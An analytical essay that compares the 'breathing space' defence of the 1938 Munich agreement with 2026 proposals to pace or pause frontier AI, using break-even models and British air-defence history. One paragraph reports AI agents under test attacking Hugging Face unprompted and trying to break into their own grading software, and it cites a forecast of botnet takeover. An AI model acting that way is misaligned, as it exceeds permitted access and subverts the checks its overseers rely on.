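# When Delay Helps the Side That Is Preparing: Munich 1938 and the Argument for Slowing AI

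## The Munich agreement and the proposals to slow AI

The Munich agreement was a settlement of 30 September 1938 in which Britain, France and Italy accepted Nazi Germany's annexation of the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking borderland of Czechoslovakia. It delayed a European war by eleven months. Defenders of the agreement have argued ever since that Britain needed those months to rearm. People who want to slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) make a similar argument, that AI systems are improving faster than anyone's ability to control them and a delay would let safety work catch up. In both cases, a delay also gives time to whoever or whatever one is preparing against.

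### The crisis of 1938 and the war that followed

Czechoslovakia had about three million German-speaking citizens, most of them in the Sudetenland, where the country also had its main border fortifications. Adolf Hitler annexed Austria in March 1938, then used the grievances of the Sudeten Germans as a pretext for threatening to invade Czechoslovakia. France was allied with Czechoslovakia. Britain was not, but its ministers doubted that it could stay out of a war between France and Germany.

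Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, flew to Germany three times that September. On the third visit, at Munich, he settled the terms with Hitler, French premier Édouard Daladier and Italian dictator Benito Mussolini. No Czechoslovak delegate took part. Chamberlain obtained a phased German occupation instead of the immediate one Hitler had threatened, as Bennett explains in *What's the context?* (2013), written for the British government's history blog. He also brought home a statement signed by Hitler about removing "possible sources of difference", and told the crowd in London that he believed it was peace for their time.

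Hardly anyone in power wanted to fight. Bennett writes that the French foreign minister pressed for an arrangement "at almost any price". The Dominions (Canada, Australia and the other self-governing countries of the Empire) did not think Czechoslovakia was worth a European war. Hitler preferred never to fight Britain, and he certainly did not want to do so yet.

On 15 March 1939 German troops occupied the rest of the Czech lands, and Slovakia became a German client state. Britain then promised to defend Poland. Germany invaded Poland on 1 September 1939, and Britain and France declared war two days later. There was little fighting on land in western Europe until Germany attacked there on 10 May 1940. France signed an armistice on 22 June. From July to October the Royal Air Force held off the German air force over southern England in the Battle of Britain, which Germany had to win before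 it could attempt an invasion.

The interval, the time between putting off a confrontation and its arrival, thus lasted eleven months if one counts to the declaration of war. Britain's air defences did not face their main test until more than twenty-one months after Munich. Writers on Munich do not always make clear which of these periods they mean.

Defenders of the agreement say that it gave Britain time, which it used to build up its air defences. Critics, including Winston Churchill, say that Germany gained more from the same year. According to the Churchill scholar Richard Langworth, Churchill held that Britain and France had been better prepared to fight in 1938 than in 1939, and that the Czechs were far more formidable than the Poles.

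### What the developers of frontier AI fear

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. The American companies that build it include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Many people at these companies worry about capability outpacing alignment. Capability is what a system can do, whether or not it is safe, and alignment is the work of making a system pursue what its developers and users intend. If capability gets far enough ahead, somebody will build a system that its makers can neither understand nor restrain.

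In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave two reasons for thinking the danger was close. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because developers were using AI to build the next generation of AI. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI models help build better models, which then do the same. This matters to any argument about delay because progress that speeds itself up leaves less and less time for everything else.

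His other reason was an incident in July 2026. A large group of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), which OpenAI was testing, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without being asked to. They also tried to break into the software that graded their performance. No one was hurt and the damage was slight, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable group that was no better aligned might be able to take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

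That last figure is one man's forecast, extrapolated from one serious incident and some milder ones, including at Anthropic. He also sells the technology, and he acknowledges that critics have accused his company of hype and of seeking regulation for its own advantage. But the worry has much wider support than the forecast. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, describes an industry in which safety measures keep failing while AI speeds up the research. He says in Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026) that most developers would rather catch up on safety before accelerating further.

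### Pause, slowdown and pacing

The proposal to buy time goes back to March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter called "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The signatories asked every AI laboratory to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The laboratories did not pause. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from such weak models, but that it makes sense now.

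Three terms have since come into use, and people sometimes confuse them. A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the speed of capability progress. A pause is the extreme case, a temporary full stop to frontier AI development. Pacing, a term that became popular in 2026, is a slowdown meant to keep capabilities from advancing faster than safety work while development continues. Amodei says explicitly that pacing does not halt model training. Companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard what they build, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

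"Adequate" is vague. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and policy proposals about AI, has a tighter definition. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing the frontier as moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. This definition includes a threshold and a date, which somebody could check. It would also cover a pause, which Amodei's use of the word excludes. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has offered a third version: progress will stay rapid but should be slower than it otherwise could be. Outsiders could not check this, because they cannot observe how fast a company could otherwise have gone.

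The industry also has not settled how to measure a slowdown. Leicht's candidates are the capabilities of the models, the allocation of compute (the computing power used to train, run and do research on AI models), and how a company divides its resources between offering its current models and developing new ones. A company could slow down by one of these measures and speed up by another.

Some people still want an actual pause. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that AI research and development should stop as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. He wants governments to then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as the United States could manage without losing to China. Amodei calls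 a pause infeasible and undesirable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the November sequel to his essay, gives his reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. Much of this disagreement is about how long the safety work will take. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two, well used, would greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks that many years are necessary.

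### Where the proposals stood in late 2026

AI companies were themselves calling for some means of slowing down well before September. In June, a week after a similar statement from Anthropic, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could coordinate action worldwide, "including slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

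At the end of July, employees of several rival companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that the world may need the option to buy time, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing. As Nolan stressed in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), the tools were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary, and the signatories were not yet asking anyone to slow down. By mid-September the number of signatories had grown to nearly 1,400, by Leicht and Singer's count. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

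Amodei's September essay went further, since he wanted the slowing to begin. Amodei set out a plan in three steps, which need not come strictly in this order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of embedded evaluators, outside examiners with roughly an employee's access, the means to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for the others.
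2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Governments would have to help, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
3. The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and as far as anyone can verify that the other side complies.

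On 12 September the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) collected the company heads' responses. Altman supported pacing and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". OpenAI also committed to embedded evaluators. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was correct and the details were unfinished. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing but objected to a handful of companies controlling it.

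Two of the most powerful people in the industry opposed slowing AI. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, argued that each laboratory already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and can set its own pace. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that market forces were enough and that no new laws were needed. Zuckerberg's argument conflicts with the employees' statement, whose signatories, including Meta's own chief scientist, describe companies under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. Huang has a financial stake in the matter, since AI developers are Nvidia's customers.

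President Trump was not persuaded either. He called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for them, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). A day later he said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", CBS News reported in *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. On 29 September he gave a more substantial reason. He said he would never "stifle" the technology and saw little point in working closely with China on it "because we’re leading. Why would I want to do anything?" *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) also reports his view that the race with China would have a winner and a loser, with no second place. Beijing had already rejected the idea of slowing down.

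On the same day Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord, which he called "morally binding". The companies made voluntary promises to set up internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The text left open the possibility of turning these steps into law later. In December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their technical controls in place a month later. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). None of these commitments limits how fast a company may develop its next model.

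So far, the only slowdowns have been ones the companies imposed on themselves. Altman said in September that OpenAI was pacing its progress, which sometimes meant not training a model. The day before, the company had halted the rollout of a new model. At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and that the wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In the sequel to his essay, he outlined legislation that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement.

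Trump and Amodei disagree partly because they have different contests in mind. Trump is concerned with the one between the United States and China, in which a leader who slows down may lose the lead. Amodei considers that contest too, but adds the one between the growth of AI capability and the work of making it safe, which has no foreign government to negotiate with and no date for the confrontation. The same slowdown could help in one contest and do harm in the other. Chamberlain's contemporaries could identify the sides more easily, yet people still dispute who gained from the delay. For Britain in 1938 and AI developers in 2026, the value of a delay depends on who is better placed when it ends.

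## How to tell which side a delay favours

A side will nearly always be stronger after a delay, but it is harder to judge whether it will be stronger relative to its opponent. Pischedda (2022), in *The Appeasement Puzzle and Competition Neglect*, points out that a government that wants to gain time has to estimate the strength of both sides now and later.

### The break-even length

Suppose a defender is deciding whether to delay a confrontation with a rival. The defender's preparation rate, b (for Britain), is how much strength it adds each month in whatever will decide the outcome. The rival's rate is g (for Germany). The delay lasts D months. The concession, P, is what the defender gives up at the start to obtain the delay, such as territory, an ally or a technical lead.

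Over the interval the defender adds b × D and the rival adds g × D, so the balance moves towards the defender by the difference. The delay favours the defender when that movement exceeds the price:

(b − g) × D > P

The two sides' starting strengths do not affect which side a delay favours, because those strengths are the same whether the sides fight now or later. A defender that is far behind can therefore gain from a delay and still lose the war.

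If b is greater than g, the defender recovers the strength it gave up for the delay (P) once the delay has lasted P ÷ (b − g). Suppose the defender gives up 30 points of strength, then adds 10 points a month while the rival adds 7. The defender gains 3 points a month on its rival and needs 10 months to break even.

| Length of the interval | Defender adds | Rival adds | Price of delay | Net result for the defender |
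| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 60 | 42 | 30 | −12 |
| 10 months | 100 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| 15 months | 150 | 105 | 30 | +15 |

If b is no greater than g, no delay is long enough to help the defender. If the two are equal, the defender never recovers what it gave up for the delay. If b is smaller, the defender's position worsens every month, so a long delay is worse than a short one.

The break-even length is very sensitive to the rival's rate, g. If g is 8 points a month instead of 7, the defender needs 15 months to break even, and if g is 9 it needs 30. A defender that estimates g at 7 when it is 9 will therefore think it needs a third of the time it does.

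What a side gives up to gain a delay can also raise g. Germany took over Czechoslovakia's arms stocks, raw materials and arms industry within six months of Munich, and Pischedda argues that they made the rapid growth of German strength possible. Counting Czechoslovakia only once, as a loss at the start, understates what Britain and France lost by delaying.

### Where the sum misleads

Fighter aircraft, fortifications and an ally's loyalty have no common unit. One way to compare the two sides anyway is to use an index, such as the one Pischedda cites, which combines military, industrial and demographic indicators into each country's share of the great powers' total power. But whoever builds an index chooses the weights, and an index made largely of manpower and industry barely changes when a country builds a new air defence system. The same year can also favour one side on land and the other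 in the air. Which side gained overall then depends on which fight one expects, and people who disagree about Munich often disagree about that.

A bigger problem is that strength may matter only up to a threshold. Suppose the defender needs 100 points of air defence to survive an attack and has 40. At 10 points a month it reaches 100 in six months, and anything it adds afterwards makes little difference. The table puts the result of a six-month interval at minus 12, which is the wrong answer for this defender, because those six months took it from defeat to survival.

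The rival's preparations also matter here, because they can raise the threshold. If each point the rival adds raises the threshold by a point, the defender closes the 60-point gap at only 3 points a month and needs 20 months. So anyone who argues for a delay on these grounds has to show that the defence grew faster than the attack it had to meet. The rival may also have its own threshold, such as the strength to defeat the defender's main ally, and crossing it could outweigh everything the defender gains.

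The sum is also valid only if the difference between the two strengths decides the outcome, but the ratio may decide it instead. If the defender starts with 40 points and the rival with 100, and each adds 10 a month for ten months, the gap is still 60 points, but the defender has gone from 40% of the rival's strength to 70%. If ratios decide wars, a weaker side can gain from a delay even when both sides prepare equally fast, so the rule that b must exceed g is too strict.

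Comparing percentage growth has the opposite fault. A side with 100 points that grows by 20% gains 20 points, while a side with 300 that grows by 10% gains 30. The smaller side grew at twice the rate, but the gap between them widened from 200 points to 210.

### Gaining time and gaining an advantage

Anyone who postpones a confrontation gains time, and nobody denies that Britain did. The breathing-space argument, that the months after Munich were useful for rearmament, is a claim about advantage, so assessing it requires g and P as well as b.

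Pischedda distinguishes two ways policymakers misjudge which side a delay favours. They miscalculate when they compare both sides over time and reach the wrong answer. They show competition neglect when they look at their own side's progress and pay too little attention to the competitor's. Psychologists and economists have observed competition neglect in many settings. In an experiment by Camerer and Lovallo, too many players entered a competitive game after learning that skill would determine the payoffs. They apparently forgot that the other entrants would also be confident in their skill. A former chairman of Walt Disney Studios similarly said that film studios release so many expensive films on the same holiday weekends because each studio thinks about how good its own film and marketing are.

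The two mistakes need different remedies, because better intelligence about the rival would help a government that miscalculates but do little for one that never compares the rival's figures with its own.

A delay can also be a good bet given what a government could know beforehand and still turn out badly. Suppose the defender in the table thinks intervals of six and fifteen months are equally likely. Its expected gain is 1.5 points, so the delay is a slightly favourable bet. If the rival then attacks after six months, the defender is 12 points worse off, though it did not reason badly. Equally, a government that never thought about the balance may get fifteen months by luck.

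The blog post *1938 vs. 1940 (2018)* (2021) objects that the breathing-space argument was made after the event, because Chamberlain presented his policy as a bid for peace, not for time. If that is right, he deserves no credit for foresight, but the objection has no bearing on whether the months helped. Hindsight also affects how harshly people judge the decision. *Appeasement Reconsidered* (Record, 2005) observes that if Hitler had died before 1939, there would have been no Second World War and "appeasement" would not have become a term of abuse. Yet Chamberlain would have made the same choice on the same evidence.

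Savic and Shirkey, in *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*, treat the value of delay as one of the main things that states facing a rising power are unsure of. That value depends on the positions of both sides and on the speed of rearmament, economic growth, alliances and new technology. In their mathematical model, several governments decide in each period whether to arm and ally against a challenger or to wait. This model too has a threshold, since resistance works only if enough governments join.

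In this model, uncertainty about the challenger's capabilities does more damage than uncertainty about its intentions. A government that knows how strong the challenger is can prepare a large enough response and wait for the challenger's intentions to become clear, but one that is certain only of the challenger's hostility cannot tell how much is enough. Savic and Shirkey also find that governments are more tempted to postpone dealing with a threat than to leave it to another country. Anyone using the sum should therefore put more effort into estimating g than into guessing what the rival wants, and should distrust their own preference for delay.

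### Why a side that expects to weaken may strike early

The table takes the length of the interval as given, but one of the two sides usually decides when it ends. In the example, the rival gains 30 points at the start and then loses 3 every month. A rival that knew this would attack the day after it received the concession, and the defender would have given up 30 points and got nothing in return.

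Fearon worked out the general theory in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two states bargain over something both want, worth 1 in each period. State A makes a demand, and state B accepts it or goes to war. A's chance of winning a war is p₁ now and a higher p₂ from the next period on. War reduces B's payoff by c, and both states value anything in the next period at a fraction δ of its value today.

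Once A is stronger, it will demand as much as B would accept without a fight. A could promise now to be moderate later, but nobody can hold it to the promise. The best offer A can make is to let B have everything in the first period. Even that will not satisfy B if

δ × p₂ − p₁ > c × (1 − δ)²

If δ is 0.9, the thing in dispute is worth a total of 10 over all periods. If A's chance of winning rises from 50 to 60 per cent, the left side is 0.04, and B attacks at once unless a war would cost it at least 4, or two fifths of everything at stake. If A's chance rises only to 55 per cent, the left side is negative and B never attacks. Only a large and rapid shift in power produces a war in this way.

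In the model, both states judge each other correctly and would like to avoid the losses of war. B still fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept once A had grown stronger, even if it does not expect an attack. Fearon's historical example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders were more willing to risk war because they saw Russian power growing. He does not think this fear caused the war by itself.

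The same problem arises when the thing in dispute is a source of strength. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, largely because the Finns believed he would use the advantage to press them for more. The Winter War followed. Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism in the bargaining over Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis. A state that gives up strategic territory to gain time also strengthens its rival for the next demand.

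*Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement* (Powell 1996) treats Britain as a weakening state that is uncertain about what the rising state wants. Concessions were better than war if Germany's aims were limited, but if they were unlimited, Britain should have fought as soon as possible. The earlier Britain stood firm, the stronger it would be if war came, but the more likely it was to fight an unnecessary war. In Powell's model, the weakening state generally makes a series of concessions. This gives a reason for appeasement unrelated to rearmament, since a state may accept a worsening balance of power for the chance that no war comes.

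The theory is a problem for the claim that Munich gave Britain a useful breathing space. Hitler had a reason to attack early if Britain was catching up with Germany, and Britain had a reason to fight in 1938 if it was falling behind. Anyone who says the delay favoured Britain should be able to explain why Hitler did not attack sooner. He may, for example, have misread the trend or had preparations of his own to finish.

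The theory does not fit the facts perfectly either. In the standard models, a rising state keeps the peace so that its power can keep growing. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, cite Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak, rising states that went to war anyway. It is safer to treat a shift in power as a motive for a state to strike early than as a prediction that it will.

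*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It describes a significant risk that a state will attack before another state develops such a system. Fearon mentions that a rising state may limit the sources of its new strength to avoid an attack. By that logic, a country that leads in AI and visibly slows down gives its rivals less reason to do something desperate.

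### The test for a slowdown in AI

In the case of AI, safety readiness corresponds to the defender's strength and AI capability to the rival's. Safety readiness is how well developers and governments could handle AI of a given capability if it arrived now. The Munich agreement left Germany free to rearm as fast as it could, whereas an AI slowdown directly slows the growth of capability. It will probably slow the preparations too, because safety researchers study and use the newest models.

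Suppose that capability will reach a dangerous level in T months at its present speed. A slowdown cuts capability progress to a fraction k of its old speed and safety progress to a fraction m. The dangerous level is now T ÷ k months away. During that time safety work proceeds at m times its old speed, so the readiness that developers and governments add before the dangerous level arrives is

m ÷ k

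times what they would have added without the slowdown. The slowdown helps only if m is greater than k, that is, if it slows safety less than it slows capability.

Suppose the dangerous level is 24 months away and the slowdown halves the speed of capability progress, so k is 0.5 and the 24 months become 48. If safety work keeps 80 per cent of its speed, those 48 months produce as much as 38.4 months at full speed, which is 1.6 times what the original 24 would have produced. If it keeps only 40 per cent, they produce 19.2 months' worth, or 0.8 times as much as the original 24. People would then have twice as long to prepare but be less ready at the end than without the slowdown.

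A rival developer that does not slow down might reach the dangerous level at 30 months. With m at 0.8, those 30 months are worth 24 months of safety work at the old speed, so the slowdown gains nothing. More generally, if safety work continues at a fraction m of its old speed, the interval has to last more than the break-even length of T ÷ m months for anyone to be better prepared. If anything brings the dangerous level sooner than that, the slowdown leaves people less prepared, even though m is greater than k.

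During a pause k is zero, so any safety work is a gain. A six-month pause with m at 0.8 adds the equivalent of 4.8 months of safety work, provided that nobody else catches up and capability does not jump ahead when the pause ends.

The gain from a slowdown may still be less than safety requires. The slowdown that yields the equivalent of 38.4 months of work at the old speed is enough if developers need 36 months to handle the dangerous level, but it provides less than a third of what they need if the requirement is ten years. Amodei and Lifland differ on how much work is needed, so they could agree on m and k and still disagree about the policy.

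All these numbers are illustrative, and they assume steady rates, which is almost certainly wrong. Recursive self-improvement would make capability grow faster as it approached the dangerous level. Safety research may be just as uneven. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects it to advance in phases. Progress is moderate until the first system with roughly human-level general ability exists. Researchers can then study that system directly, and progress is very rapid for weeks or months. It stays fairly fast for about another year, slows for several years, and finally becomes very slow. If Bostrom is right, a month gained just after that system exists is worth far more than a month gained today. In many of the cases he models, the best course is to reach that point quickly and then pause briefly.

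Bostrom also asks how long a wait is justified, which can't be worked out from m ÷ k. In his model, a short wait is best if safety progress is very fast, because the danger soon falls far enough, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. The longest waits make sense at rates in between. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might cure disease and ageing, so the harm from waiting grows with time, unlike the loss from delay at Munich. If each month of waiting loses w points, the first inequality becomes (b − g − w) × D > P.

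The delays he finds best are mostly under ten years, but they depend on large assumptions. He assumes a successful superintelligence would raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400, and he counts only the interests of people already alive. Someone who gives weight to future generations has reason to wait much longer.

### The limits of the Munich analogy

Politicians have misused the Munich analogy before. Record traces it through American decisions about war from Korea in 1950 to Iraq in 2003. President Johnson thought that leaving Vietnam would be doing what Chamberlain did. Before the invasion of Iraq, George W. Bush said that time was not on America's side, and the war's supporters argued that Saddam Hussein would be far more dangerous later. In effect, they claimed that g was greater than b, but they relied on the comparison with Hitler instead of measuring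 g. Record notes that twelve years of war and sanctions had broken the Iraqi threat by 2003.

In *Analogies at War* (1992), a study of American decisions on Vietnam, Yuen Foong Khong argued that policymakers tend to pick analogies for their superficial similarity to the current case and then keep them despite contrary evidence. DiMuccio (1998) complained in *Review Essay* that most journalists and politicians, and even many scholars, had ignored the serious research on appeasement and relied on its failure in the 1930s. That research reaches differing conclusions. Treisman (2004) considers the usual presumption against appeasement far too strong when a state has limited resources and many challengers. Britain was in that position in the 1930s, with interests under threat in Europe, the Mediterranean and East Asia.

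Munich is also an extreme case. Record argues that no threat to the United States since 1945 has matched Hitler, who wanted a war and could be neither appeased nor deterred. With such a rival, the only question is when war will come, but few rivals are like that. An opponent of slowing AI could call it appeasement of China, and a supporter could call it a breathing space. Neither label shows how fast each side would prepare, what the delay would sacrifice or how long it would last.

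AI differs fundamentally from the crisis of 1938 in that the hazard is partly the technology itself. The encyclopedia entry *State vs. step risk* distinguishes a state risk, which accumulates while a condition lasts, from a step risk, which comes from moving to a new one. The chance that an asteroid hits the Earth is a state risk. Building a superintelligence is mainly a step risk, and the developers who fear it are the people who would take the step. They need only their competitors' consent to postpone it, whereas Britain had no such power over the German army.

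In AI, both rivals can also lose, whereas in the comparison for 1938 every German gain counted against Britain. If the United States and China each build systems they cannot control, a lead of several months will not protect the country that is ahead. A slowdown may leave that country safer even if it shrinks the lead, although a country that fears domination by its rival more than an accident will weigh safety against its lead differently.

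For the same reason, a slowdown can be mutual. The historian Niall Ferguson compares the AI race with the nuclear race of the late 1950s and early 1960s, after which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their arsenals. He argues for a similar détente with China over AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026). The AI Futures Project went further in July 2026, proposing to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It would prefer to do this through a deal between the United States and China. The newsletter *FP! Week In Review #41* dismissed this as an absurd premise. The deal would depend on each side being able to verify that the other was complying.

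If such a deal held and the rival in the example above also halved its speed, the rival would reach the dangerous level at 60 months instead of 30. The leader would get there first, at 48 months. By then, safety work would again have achieved 1.6 times what it would have without the slowdown, whereas the rival's arrival at 30 months wiped out that whole gain.

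## The case that the year after Munich favoured Britain

On 20 September 1938, ten days before the Munich agreement, the Cabinet received a secret note on whether Britain should fight Germany over Czechoslovakia. Its author was General Ismay, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British military planning. Ismay (1938), in *Conclusion of Note from General Ismay to the British Cabinet*, expected that Germany, once it had absorbed Czechoslovakia, could probably field stronger armies against France and Britain. He also thought Germany might keep its lead in bombers. He nevertheless concluded that "time is in our favour", and that if war had to come, Britain would do better to fight in six to twelve months. His argument has four steps:

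1. The greatest danger to Britain was a rapid defeat from the air.
2. Britain could not ward off such an attack in 1938.
3. It could improve its defences against bombing faster than Germany could improve its ability to bomb, provided that it made the necessary effort.
4. Britain should therefore fight later if it had to fight at all, even against a stronger German army.

Ismay considered an air attack Germany's "only chance of a rapid decision". If Britain survived the opening of the war, it could draw on the resources of an empire. The chiefs of staff wrote that same week, in a paper quoted by Murray (2014), that those resources gave them confidence in the ultimate outcome. Britain therefore had to reach a threshold, a defence good enough to survive, rather than match Germany's air force.

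Air Force commanders made the same case after the war. John Slessor, one of the Air Ministry's planners in 1938, recalled his "profound relief" that Britain did not have to find out that September how dangerous German bombers were. Grimwood's *Aftermath of Munich* quotes his claim that the year's "breathing space" helped redress the balance between British defence and German attack.

### The fear of a knock-out blow

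A knock-out blow meant a massive bombing offensive, aimed mainly at London, that would end a war before Britain could mobilise. Fear of such an attack went back to the First World War. According to Grimwood, German bombers killed or wounded 594 people in one daylight raid on London in 1917, and every bomber escaped. Crossland, in *Britain's Air Defences and the Munich Crisis*, describes how cinema audiences in the 1930s watched the West End burn in *Things to Come*, a film of H. G. Wells's fantasy of air power. On 24 September 1938 Chamberlain told the Cabinet that, while flying over London on his way back from Germany, he had imagined a German bomber on the same course and wondered how he could protect the thousands of homes below.

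The fear of German bombing was exaggerated. Postan, in *From Peace to War, October 1938 to June 1940*, part of the official history of British war production, writes that both government and public overestimated the destruction a first attack would cause and expected it to be militarily decisive. Better evidence comes from September 1940 to May 1941, when Germany bombed British cities by night and Britain did not surrender. Germany was then flying from airfields much closer than any it had in 1938, and at a time when Britain had few means of finding a bomber in the dark. A smaller effort from farther away is unlikely to have forced Britain to surrender in 1938.

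In the summer of 1940 Britain faced a different danger. Germany hoped to destroy Fighter Command, the part of the Royal Air Force that defended the country, and then invade. An invasion required an army on the Channel coast and ships to carry it, and Germany had neither in 1938. Murray doubts that its navy could even have invaded Norway then. Ismay was right that Britain would need a strong air defence, even though he misjudged how it might lose.

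### Britain's air defences from 1938 to 1940

During the Munich crisis the government deployed a large part of the home defences. *The Eve of the War*, a chapter of the official history of Britain's defence (Collier, 1957), calls the exercise "a convincing demonstration of unreadiness for war". Fighter Command could mobilise 29 squadrons. Only five had a modern fighter, the Hurricane, and its guns did not yet work above 15,000 feet. Five more had Gladiators, biplanes that could take on a bomber but not a modern fighter. The other 19 had even older aircraft. There were no fighters in storage to replace losses.

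The rest of Britain's air defences were no better. Radar covered the coast only from the Wash to Dungeness. London had 142 of its planned 450 barrage balloons, which flew on cables to keep bombers high. The gunners had about a third of the anti-aircraft guns that a committee had proposed in 1937, and some of these did not work or had come with the wrong ammunition.

The figures below come from Collier and Postan, Collier's later chapter *The Battle of Britain*, and Dye's *Logistics and the Battle of Britain*.

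| | September 1938 | September 1939 | Summer 1940 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fighter squadrons | 29 | 39 | 58 |
| Squadrons with Hurricanes or Spitfires | 5 | 26 | about 50 |
| Heavy anti-aircraft guns | about 340 | 695 | about 1,200 |
| Searchlights | 1,430 | 2,700 | nearly 4,000 |
| Barrage balloons | 142 | 624 | 1,466 |
| Radar | partial cover, the Wash to Dungeness | 20 stations working, with imperfect equipment | nearly complete in the south and east |

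Britain's defences improved by more than the rise in numbers, because the equipment also got better. In 1938 nearly all the heavy guns were reconditioned 3-inch guns scarcely fit to deal with modern aircraft, whereas 425 of the 695 in 1939 were modern. By then Fighter Command also had about 300 aircraft in reserve. Ismay had also counted passive defence, meaning measures that protect people on the ground. The crisis itself helped with this, as the number of volunteers for air-raid warden duty and similar work doubled from half a million in the few months after it.

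Some defenders of Munich have overstated Britain's weakness in 1938. Air Marshal Sir Robert Saundby, who was second in command of Britain's bombers later in the war, said that Britain had no working radar station at the time of Munich, according to The Press' *Britain's 1939 Defences* (1953). That conflicts with Collier's account of partial cover in the south-east. Collier's detailed official history is more reliable than Saundby's contribution to a newspaper argument fifteen years after the event. The difference matters because the stretch of coast with radar faced Germany and included the approaches to London.

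### Why the parts had to work together

In 1940 a bomber from the Calais area could reach London in under half an hour, and a British fighter needed at least ten minutes to climb to 20,000 feet. Without early warning, Fighter Command would have had to keep aircraft in the air all day in the hope of meeting a raid. Dowding (1946), in *Battle of Britain Despatch*, his report as head of Fighter Command, called the radar chain a "vital factor". Radar was useful only as part of a larger system, which worked like this:

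1. Radar stations on the coast detected aircraft over the sea and reported their positions to a filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters, where staff removed the false reports.
2. Headquarters identified the raid and assigned it to a group, which was responsible for one region of the country.
3. The group ordered particular squadrons into the air.
4. A controller in one of the group's sectors guided the fighters towards the raid by radio. Nobody else on the ground spoke to the formation leaders.

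Once the bombers had crossed the coast, the Observer Corps tracked them by sight and sound. It reported to the sectors and groups first, and then to headquarters, because the sectors and groups needed the information soonest. The controllers also had to know where their own fighters were, so the fighters' radios sent automatic signals that ground stations used to locate the aircraft.

Much of the air defence system's design existed before Munich. Researchers at Bawdsey on the Suffolk coast had been developing the filter room since 1937, and pilots had practised guided interceptions from Biggin Hill, as Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities* recounts. But in September 1938 Britain was short of stations, telephone lines, good radios and trained operators.

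This is why completing the system resembled crossing a threshold. Each part did much more good when the others were in place. Radar reports helped little if the only fighters available could not catch the bombers, and even a Hurricane was of little use if nobody could tell its pilot where to go. The threshold was not sharp, because a partial chain could still give warning of some raids and the full one was far from perfect. Even in August and September 1940, fewer than a third of the fighter sorties sent to intercept a raid met the enemy.

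### What the German air force could do in 1938

The weakness of British defences in 1938 mattered only if Germany could exploit it. By Collier's figures, the German air force, the Luftwaffe, had 1,128 bombers on 26 September, of which 1,040 were fit to fly. It had 744 fully trained bomber crews and another 427 partly trained.

Murray describes a much weaker force, with barely half of its aircraft ready for operations, pilots who were still largely untrained and no reserves. The two accounts probably describe different moments. Before Munich the Luftwaffe rushed through partial overhauls of about 60 per cent of its front-line aircraft and took others from its training schools to fill the squadrons. It could therefore put most of its bombers into the air in late September, but it would have struggled to replace those it lost.

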